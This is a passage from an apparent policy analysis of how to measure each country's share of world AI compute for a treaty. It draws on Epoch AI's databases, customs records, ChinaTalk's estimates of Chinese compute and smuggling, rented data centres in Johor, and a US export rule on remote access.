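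Prices are the least certain part of the calculation because large buyers negotiate in private, some chips are sold inside complete servers that cost more, and analysts disagree about what the chips cost. Epoch AI allows for a price of $27,000 to $35,000 for a Hopper chip in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies' chips. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates a price from production costs and an assumed profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a figure the company released. Cambricon, a Chinese designer added to the five already in the database, reports units in its annual accounts. For Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' volume estimates without a revenue figure to support them, so Huawei's total is one of the least certain.

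### From chips to owners

In April 2026 Epoch AI added a database of owners, which divides the chips sold among their buyers. Most of the work concerns Nvidia's customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this database, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. For example, analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of the total, so Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data-centre revenue.

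Epoch's staff then compare the result with each company's reported capital spending. This led them to raise Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure would have meant that the part of Meta's budget spent on Nvidia shrank during an AI building boom. They assign Google's own chips to Google and Amazon's to Amazon. For xAI, they use the capacity of its data centres.

The database lists China as a single category, with no breakdown by company. Epoch AI includes the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules, Nvidia's earlier sales there, some AMD chips, and all the chips Huawei sold. If a Chinese company bought ordinary Nvidia chips for a data centre abroad, the category might therefore exclude them.

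Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google the largest holding, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI puts the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

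American companies must own more than 71%, since that figure leaves out xAI and CoreWeave, a large American cloud provider. Their exact share is hard to establish because Epoch AI's *FAQ* does not fully break down the roughly 24% of the world's compute that belongs to neither the five hyperscalers nor the Chinese category. That 24% includes smaller cloud companies from several countries, research laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that foreign governments support. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of them. Negotiators who chose ownership as their rule would have a minimum for the United States, an estimate for China, and no figure for France, Japan or Saudi Arabia.

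Epoch AI also defines ownership informally, assigning chips to the company that controls them even when outside investors own part of the data centre through a joint venture. A treaty would need a stricter definition, and companies could then structure their joint ventures to take advantage of it.

Some errors in the estimates would matter little to a treaty based on shares. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch's staff believe, most owners' totals would rise together and their shares would hardly change. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that two owners' error ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which of them has more. China's share is less protected from error, because the estimate for Huawei's chips can be wrong independently of the estimate for Nvidia's.

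### From sales to countries

The owners database does not locate the chips, so in October 2026 Epoch AI added a third database, which uses customs records. Most leading chips come from Taiwan, so those installed elsewhere must cross at least one border, where somebody declares them. Chips that China makes for itself cross no border, so Epoch's staff add domestic production to the imports. Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the United States since 2022 comes from this calculation, which also gives China about 10%.

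China's 10% is about twice the share that Chinese companies own. The difference between owning and hosting chips explains little of the gap. Epoch AI believes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, so for that difference to explain the gap, foreign firms would have to own about half of the compute in the country.

Smuggled chips explain more of the difference. The 5% excludes them, and including Epoch AI's median estimate of them would add about three percentage points. Customs data can include some of these chips, because a smuggler who deceives the exporting country may still declare the goods on arrival.

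Some of the remainder may come from converting money into computing power. Customs declarations record the value of goods, and the chips Nvidia designed for China gave less speed per dollar. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales methodology, largely from the H20, a heavily weakened version of Hopper. Converting dollars to H100e at the same price for all countries would therefore overstate China's share.

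The 5% and 10% figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so both are too low for a treaty meant to reflect who can develop powerful models.

### Weaknesses of customs and shipment data

AI chips have no customs code of their own. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, a page by the trade-data company OEC, uses code 854231 (processors and controllers) as a proxy for AI chips and code 847180 (computer units) as a proxy for servers. The chip code also covers the processors in cars, phones and washing machines, so its total can fall while sales of AI chips rise. World trade under the code fell by 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, while Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware more than tripled over almost the same twelve months, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. Even if all of that hardware had been traded under the code, it would have made up only about 13% of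 the 2023 total.

Many chips also cross the border inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the United States reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Those imports and domestic production account for about half of the chips Americans consume, and the rest presumably arrive in finished goods. For AI chips, those goods are mostly servers, so a count by country has to include servers and estimate how much of each server's price is due to AI chips.

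Server assembly also makes it harder to count installed chips by country. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to a bank's study reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter to the United States*. But Mexico also buys many servers from Taiwan, worth $28.4 billion according to S&P Global (2026). A server that goes from Taiwan to Mexico and on to Texas appears in both Mexican and US import records, so a simple sum of imports would include it in Mexico's total even though it only passed through a factory there.

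Subtracting a country's exports from its imports removes this double count if the goods enter and leave under the same code and at a similar price, but often they do not. If a factory imports loose processors and exports finished servers, its country will record net imports of processors and net exports of servers, and will appear to be a heavy user of chips that actually left inside the servers.

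Trading hubs distort the records in a similar way. Hong Kong heads OEC's list of processor importers for 2023, although it forwards much of what it receives. AEI notes that the United Nations treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that moves between them counts as an export. Taiwan, where most of these chips originate, is missing from some datasets. According to the website World Trade Atlas, the database it uses puts Taiwan under "Other Asia", which was the largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024.

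Nvidia's published breakdown of revenue by country is of little help for locating installed chips, because the company has classified customers by billing address and by headquarters, and the chips may go elsewhere. Under the billing rule, a purchase billed to an office in Singapore would count toward Singapore even if every chip went to Malaysia. Under the headquarters rule, an American cloud company's purchases count as American wherever it installs the chips.

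Shipment figures also exceed the number of chips in operation. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers, and Epoch AI adds that installation can take further weeks or months. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold 20 million H100e and 16 million were in operation, a gap of ten or eleven weeks at that year's pace of growth.

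The delay affects shares as well as totals, because it most overstates the capacity of whichever state is buying fastest. If two states had equal capacity in operation, but one quadrupled its stock every year while the other doubled it, a delay of about ten weeks would make the first appear to have about 15% more capacity.

The cumulative figures still include retired chips, which produces a smaller error in the other direction. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be out of service. China's share of owned compute has fallen over time, which means its chips are older on average than American ones. Its share of working chips could therefore be slightly lower than its share of all chips sold, unless Chinese firms keep old hardware running because they can't easily replace it.

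Despite these faults, customs data have an advantage for a treaty that the other sources lack, because two governments record the same shipment. If one state's declared exports do not match another's declared imports, either can ask why. A mismatch of this kind in Malaysian and Chinese server records led Epoch AI to suspect smuggling. The check fails if both governments want the figure to be low, and it does not cover chips that a state makes at home, for which inspectors would need factory records. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments gather intelligence on capacity abroad and require companies to report their largest systems and total capacity.

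A treaty that set duties in proportion to these shares would give the United States about five times China's burden under the supercomputer list's 16-bit figures and about fourteen times under the ownership figures. Negotiators could remove much of that difference by agreeing on a unit, on whether to count chips by owner or by location, and on an allowance for smuggled chips. The table's H100e shares for the supercomputer list are recalculated from the list's published totals.

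| Method | Date | Unit | Attribution rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer list | March 2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s | Location | about 75% | about 15% |
| Supercomputer list | March 2025 | H100e | Location | about 80% | about 10% |
| Chip sales divided among owners | End of 2025 | H100e | Owner | at least 71% (five companies) | just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Customs records and domestic production | Chips since 2022, published October 2026 | AI compute | Destination | 72% | about 10%, with Chinese-made chips |

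## How much compute China has

The counts in the previous table exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In it, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up the computing power that Chinese firms obtain through every channel. He estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

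### Adding up the supply

| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented. The sellers are public companies, and after the American export controls of October 2022 Nvidia designed models just for China, so every sale of those models is a sale to China. Before that, China bought the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, and Zakaria had to estimate China's share of those sales.

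Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed chips, and nine smaller companies for the other 200,000. Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. Zakaria assigned a range to each known or reported site and added a multiplier, necessarily a guess, for undiscovered access. Zakaria then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of the results.

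The ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million). The true total would lie at either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be safer, since the ranges for smuggling and renting are largely judgement. Zakaria says he is confident only that his total is right to within an order of magnitude.

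### The estimate from demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published a day later, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, though he and Zakaria did not compare figures until both had finished.

Corvino started with inference, listing the services that run on Chinese models and estimating how many chips, running continuously, each would need. The total was 237,000 H100e. The largest item, 50,000 H100e for use by Chinese businesses, is typical of his method. OpenAI has disclosed how many of its business customers exceed certain volumes of tokens, and from this he estimated that serving OpenAI's business customers takes at least 41,000 H100e. He added a rough amount for other American companies, then assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.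 He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allows for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

Chips that serve customers are idle part of the time, so Corvino divided the inference figure by an assumed utilisation of 55%:

237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.

For training, he took the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, because he suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. He then scaled it up to five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and several state bodies, and added other kinds of models and failed experiments. The result was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so

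298 million / 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e.

Together these come to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino regards as the minimum China could have. He assumes that only 20% of the chips China has ever bought are in use at any given time, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. He bases the 20% on conversations and on the range other analysts commonly propose. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

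This last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle between requests and training chips that are idle between runs. If training is averaged over the year, about 271,000 H100e are in use, and if those are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is only about 1.4 million H100e. If the 20% instead means the share of China's chips that are in service, then four fifths are out of service, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply one fifth for the whole world at the end of 2025.

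The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. Varying a single input across its plausible values moves Corvino's total from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so his method would have seemed to confirm almost any total within Zakaria's range. He concedes that both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. His calculation is more useful as a lower limit, because a country with far fewer than half a million H100e could hardly run the services that Chinese companies are known to run.

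### Estimating what smugglers brought in

Sellers' accounts do not record smuggled chips as Chinese purchases, so analysts have to estimate their number from court cases, press investigations and trade records. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. Zakaria used their estimate, counting each chip as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from his own simulation. He had raised the 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000, after news broke of one large criminal case.

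Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling into China through 2025 using evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and evidence of chips reaching buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two counts should be about the same.

For diversion, the researchers collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of this: an indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and press reports about chips apparently missing from data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the researchers applied a discount. They then allowed for cases that nobody had noticed:

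smuggled compute = known compute that reached China / share of smuggling that becomes known.

The report's central value for that share is about 25%, partly because investigators detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This implies that about 130,000 H100e remained in the known cases after the discount. The estimate would rise to 1.3 million with a detection rate of 10% and fall to about 160,000 with a rate of 80%. Both rates are within the report's plausible range, although one of its notes puts the upper end at 60%.

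To estimate resale, the researchers followed CNAS and multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The number of dealers is fairly well supported, since in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and for most of the period the researchers used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer, they estimate 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

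Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The resulting lower limit is well above that of either estimate alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent, but several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence.

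The gap between Epoch's 660,000 and Zakaria's 452,000 comes partly from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, in which a single B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The medians are closer in number of chips, at 466,000 and 378,000. The mix of chips also affects the 2024 figure. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, and its estimate is 103,000 H100e using Epoch's conversion, rather than the 140,000 that Zakaria used.

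According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China. Reuters could not verify this. Epoch AI had counted about 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. If the larger number is right, known cases involve considerably more chips, but the estimated total may rise much less, because Epoch's model already assumed that most smuggling was undiscovered.

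### The Malaysian trade gap

Trade records provide a check that does not depend on a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade declarations for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI values the servers in the Supermicro case, which amount to 141,000 H100e, at $2.5 billion. At that price per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap corresponds to about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median estimate for all smuggling. If the declared values reflect black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, the gap represents as little as half that much compute.

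Such a gap can also have an innocent cause. Customs offices may differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country, so China could list a server as Malaysian when Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. The comparison also misses any chips that were hidden from Chinese customs or declared as something else. The comparison makes smuggling on the scale of Epoch's lower estimates more credible, but it can't distinguish between 300,000 and 1.6 million.

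Manufacturers' records can sometimes show who first bought chips that were later found in China. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. An inspectorate with access to such records could identify the first buyer of any machine it found. Malaysia's government apparently has no list of these buyers, since its trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

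### Counting Huawei's chips through their memory

Estimates of China's own production also vary. McGuire collects several for 2025 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire doubled the highest of these to 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Epoch AI has since adopted 800,000 as its estimate for Huawei in 2025. At Zakaria's conversion rate for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips is about 460,000 H100e, as much as all of China's legal imports.

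These estimates depend heavily on the supply of memory. An AI chip combines dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that supplies them with data. Most leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories produce little of it, so Huawei can run out of memory long before it runs out of dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only enough memory for a fraction of them.

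Epoch AI estimated how many Huawei chips each source of memory could support in 2026. Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, plus some smuggled in 2025, would be enough for 430,000 Ascend 910Cs. HBM from two Chinese manufacturers would support 240,000 of the newer 950DT, and more smuggled HBM another 80,000. Huawei also makes the 950PR, which uses a slower but more plentiful type of memory, and Epoch AI allows for 750,000 of these. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. This matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the 750,000 figure also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans.

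Chips counted as China's "domestic" production may contain silicon made in Taiwan. McGuire reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A 910C chip contains two dies, so these would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Inspectors who relied on the records of Chinese silicon factories would miss all of these dies.

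### Where H100-equivalents mislead

H100e ignores memory speed, so it is a particularly poor measure of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but it has unusually fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a model to users.

China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to the estimate of its total. If each H20 counted as a full H100 because of its memory, that total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. China's share of the world stock would rise by less than this suggests, because a fair comparison would also rate everyone else's chips by memory.

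H100e seems to overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C is rated at 0.77 H100e, but McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that it performs only 60% as well as an H100. At that level, the 650,000 910Cs in Zakaria's count would equal 390,000 H100e rather than about 499,000. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power by rated speed, but cautions that this may not hold in practice.

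Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using several times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* cautions in response that a single national total is an incomplete measure. Corvino thinks China could have plenty of chips for inference and still be short of the good ones it needs for training. Using the total would then overstate China's contribution in a treaty concerned with the next frontier model, but might understate it in one concerned with how many copies of a model a state can run.

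### What the official figures could mean

China's authorities publish figures of their own, in different units. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, according to which the country's AI compute reached 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. This is 1,590 exaFLOP/s, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second. The comment does not give the length of the numbers in question, and the conversion depends on it:

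- If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.
- If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 0.8 million.
- If it refers to 32-bit operations, and halving the bit length doubles the speed, it equals about 3.2 million.

The 16-bit reading fits the other evidence best. Officials counting installations in China would have no reason to include rented machines in Malaysia, and without rented compute, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e. They might also exclude smuggled chips, which would lower his figure to about 1.4 million, or include older or smaller chips that he ignored. On the 16-bit reading, the supercomputer list from March 2025 covered about an eighth of the official total, which is plausible because its compilers believe it contains 10–20% of the world's capacity.

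A national token count is a poor guide to a country's stock of chips unless we also know which models processed the tokens. As a reader of ChinaTalk points out, the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, has put the country's AI use at 140 trillion tokens a day. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, China would need 7.3 million H100e running constantly, about thirty times his figure for inference. China probably doesn't have that many chips. The official count probably includes a great many tokens from small models, which need far less computation per token.

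A state could change its declared total by a factor of four just by choosing a different number format, while reporting its hardware truthfully.

### From a total to a share

Against Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025, Zakaria's estimate works out as follows:

- lower end: 1.8 / 20 = 9%
- central estimate: 2.8 / 20 = 14%
- upper end: 4.8 / 20 = 24%

If a treaty doubled a state's duties when its share reached 10% and again at 20%, China could fall into any of the three classes. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the range narrows to 2.2–4 million H100e, a share of 11–20%, which still reaches the upper threshold. Uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips accounts for about three quarters of the width of the full range, so better data on Huawei or on legal sales would narrow it only a little. If the treaty counted chips by location and ignored renting,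 the central estimate of China's share would fall to 9%, with a range of roughly 6–15%.

The world total also has errors, and if it were 20% too high or too low, the range for China's share would widen to about 7% to 30%. The national and world totals also need to refer to the same date. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so using a world total three months older than the national one would inflate China's share by about a third.

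In November 2026, ChinaTalk published results from a new model of Chinese compute, in which rented chips make up about a fifth of the supply, down from more than a third in the April estimate. Among the large clusters that can train the most advanced models, they make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk also puts all of China's rented compute at the equivalent of roughly 1.12 million Nvidia H200s, each counted as one H100e. If that is a fifth of the total, China has between 5.5 and 6 million H100e, twice the April figure.

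China's share has probably changed much less. If the world stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 46 million H100e by mid-November, and China's share would be 12–13%. The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate of 4.6 million H100e for China in 2026, including about 1 million rented, and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. On the same extrapolation, 4.6 million would be 10–11% of the world stock.

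Neither government can easily check the total. The United States can get sales figures from Nvidia and could require cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers, but when Zakaria asked the four largest American providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would tell him. The Chinese government, whose duties would depend on the figure, is in a better position to calculate it, because the firms that buy, rent and use the chips are Chinese, and Epoch AI notes that reselling smuggled chips is legal in China.

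## Data centres in Johor and rented compute

Most of the chips that Chinese firms are known or suspected to rent abroad are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a smaller number are on the Indonesian island of Batam. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual sites to count about 0.7 million H100e added there from January to October 2026. The sites matter for frontier training, which ChinaTalk's November model limits to clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In that model, rented chips are about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use for frontier training. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

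Three data centres in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with suspected Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third, MY06. Most of the remaining compute is at an Oracle site on Batam.

### Working out who the tenants are

Nusajaya is the best documented of the Johor sites. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that its capacity rose from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. The October figure makes it about three quarters the size of the fifth-largest data centre in Epoch AI's directory. Epoch AI inferred the last increase from spring images of four nearly complete buildings, allowing three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity. About 300,000 of ChinaTalk's 0.7 million H100e therefore depend on an assumed building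 schedule.

The evidence about tenants is less direct. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Bridge Data Centres brings online first phase of Johor, Malaysia data centre* (Tan, 2022) named ByteDance as the main tenant of MY06 when the site opened. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials objected.

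Each of these clues has a weakness. The 69% is a share of revenue across all of DayOne's sites, which according to Asia Times extend from Tokyo to Finland, and a customer may rent space for ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Tan's report predates most of the AI boom. The Oracle lease may not have been for Batam alone, since 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips would equal about 250,000 H100e, three times the capacity Epoch estimates there.

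Chinese models provide some independent support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those firms could only have rented or smuggled such chips. The analysis cannot show which they did, so it doesn't establish that any particular firm used data centres in Johor.

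Public evidence leaves the total very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates it at 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, and describes the lower figure as more likely if press reports are accurate.

### The same chips under three rules

Nusajaya and Batam show how much the attribution rule can change a national total, because their ownership differs. DayOne runs the buildings at Nusajaya, but Epoch lists the chips' owner as unknown. On Batam, Oracle owns about 84,000 H100e in buildings leased from DayOne, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026). The table shows what the two sites add to each state's total, in H100e.

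| Rule | Malaysia | Indonesia | United States | China | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 584,000 | 84,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner of the chips | 0 | 0 | 84,000 | 0 | 584,000 |
| User, if all tenants are Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 668,000 | 0 |
| User, cautious reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 403,000 | 265,000 |

The cautious reading gives ByteDance 69% of Nusajaya, in line with DayOne's revenue, and leaves Batam unassigned because Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease.

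The choice of rule hardly affects the United States. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the world stock would have been about 41 million H100e in early October, with some 30 million in the United States. Batam's 84,000 would be equal to about 0.3% of the US stock. The choice matters more for China. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has 4.4 to 4.8 million H100e apart from rented chips, and the two sites would add about 15% to that, or about 9% on the cautious reading.

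Malaysia's position depends almost entirely on whether chips are counted by host country or by user. Under a host count, Nusajaya alone gives Malaysia about 1.4% of the world stock. Under the earlier assumptions, about a twentieth of the site's chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months. A treaty with a threshold for installed chips could therefore class Malaysia with the leading AI states, although no Malaysian developer appears on Epoch's mid-2025 list of runs above 10^25 FLOP. Under a user count, Nusajaya might add nothing to Malaysia's total.

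The unknown owner at Nusajaya is probably not a Chinese company, at least officially. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the firm is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. A Chinese developer can avoid the requirement by using chips that a non-Chinese company has bought. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance planned to use about 90,000 H100e this way, through the cloud provider Aolani Cloud.

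Malaysia's foreign tenants include American as well as Chinese companies. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) describes an agreement for OpenAI to use two planned Malaysian data centres run by the Australian company Firmus. Counting chips by location would assign these to Malaysia, counting by user would assign them to the United States, and counting by owner would assign them to Australia if Firmus also owns them.

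The listed owner of a site's chips can also change without any chip moving. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that in October Epoch changed the owner of the chips at a site in China from VNET, the site's operator, to "ByteDance (speculative)". Both companies are Chinese, so China's total stayed the same. A similar revision at Nusajaya could shift 584,000 H100e from one country's total to another's.

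### What each state can control

Malaysia, as host, could inspect Nusajaya or cut off its electricity, but it may not know what it is hosting. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The owner of the chips can refuse service, as Oracle did with Tencent, and so can a company that owns only the building. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, ended its Malaysian contract with Megaspeed after the United States began investigating Megaspeed for smuggling. Bridge then reassigned the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. A treaty that attributes chips by ownership would have to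 specify whether it means ownership of the chips or of the building, since DayOne and Oracle have opposite roles at Nusajaya and Batam.

If ByteDance trains a model in Johor, it decides what to train, what safeguards to apply and whether to publish the result. Malaysia's government has little influence over those choices short of closing the data centre. Counting compute by the user's country also matches Epoch's record of training runs. A treaty that combined that record with a count of chips by host country would attribute the run to China and the hardware to Malaysia.

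States would have reason to disagree about the rule. Malaysia would prefer to count compute by user and China by host, and if each applied its preferred rule, neither would include the compute at Nusajaya in its own total.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu study public clouds, whose providers rent computing power to any customer. They distinguish between the country where the compute is, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the firm that supplies the chips. Using the method of their earlier census, they examined nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training.

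A negotiator could use the census to see which countries host cloud AI. It is less useful for setting shares, because it counts a region with a thousand chips the same as one with half a million. It also omits buildings let to a single large tenant, because it covers only public clouds. The United States claims authority over the chips at Nusajaya because Nvidia, an American supplier, designed them, even though the United States is not the host and may be neither the owner nor the user.

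### The American definition of use

The United States exercised that authority in November 2026, when BIS released an interim final rule to stop Chinese firms from renting chips that they may not buy. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has finished commenting on it, and this one came into force on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Although the rule is an export control, it has to define when a company counts as the user of someone else's chips, as would a treaty based on use.

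A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than a year to reach 10^25. The threshold is thus far below frontier scale, and Nusajaya has about 770 times that capacity.

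The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use, regardless of the work done with it. A firm that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would seem to exceed the limit, while a firm that rented 700 for three years would not, even though it could do over a hundred times as much work. This makes the rule easier to apply, because the number of chips is in the rental contract, but it also makes the rule a poor guide to how much training takes place.

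A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. ByteDance is therefore still restricted when it rents compute through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence when another company uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted one.

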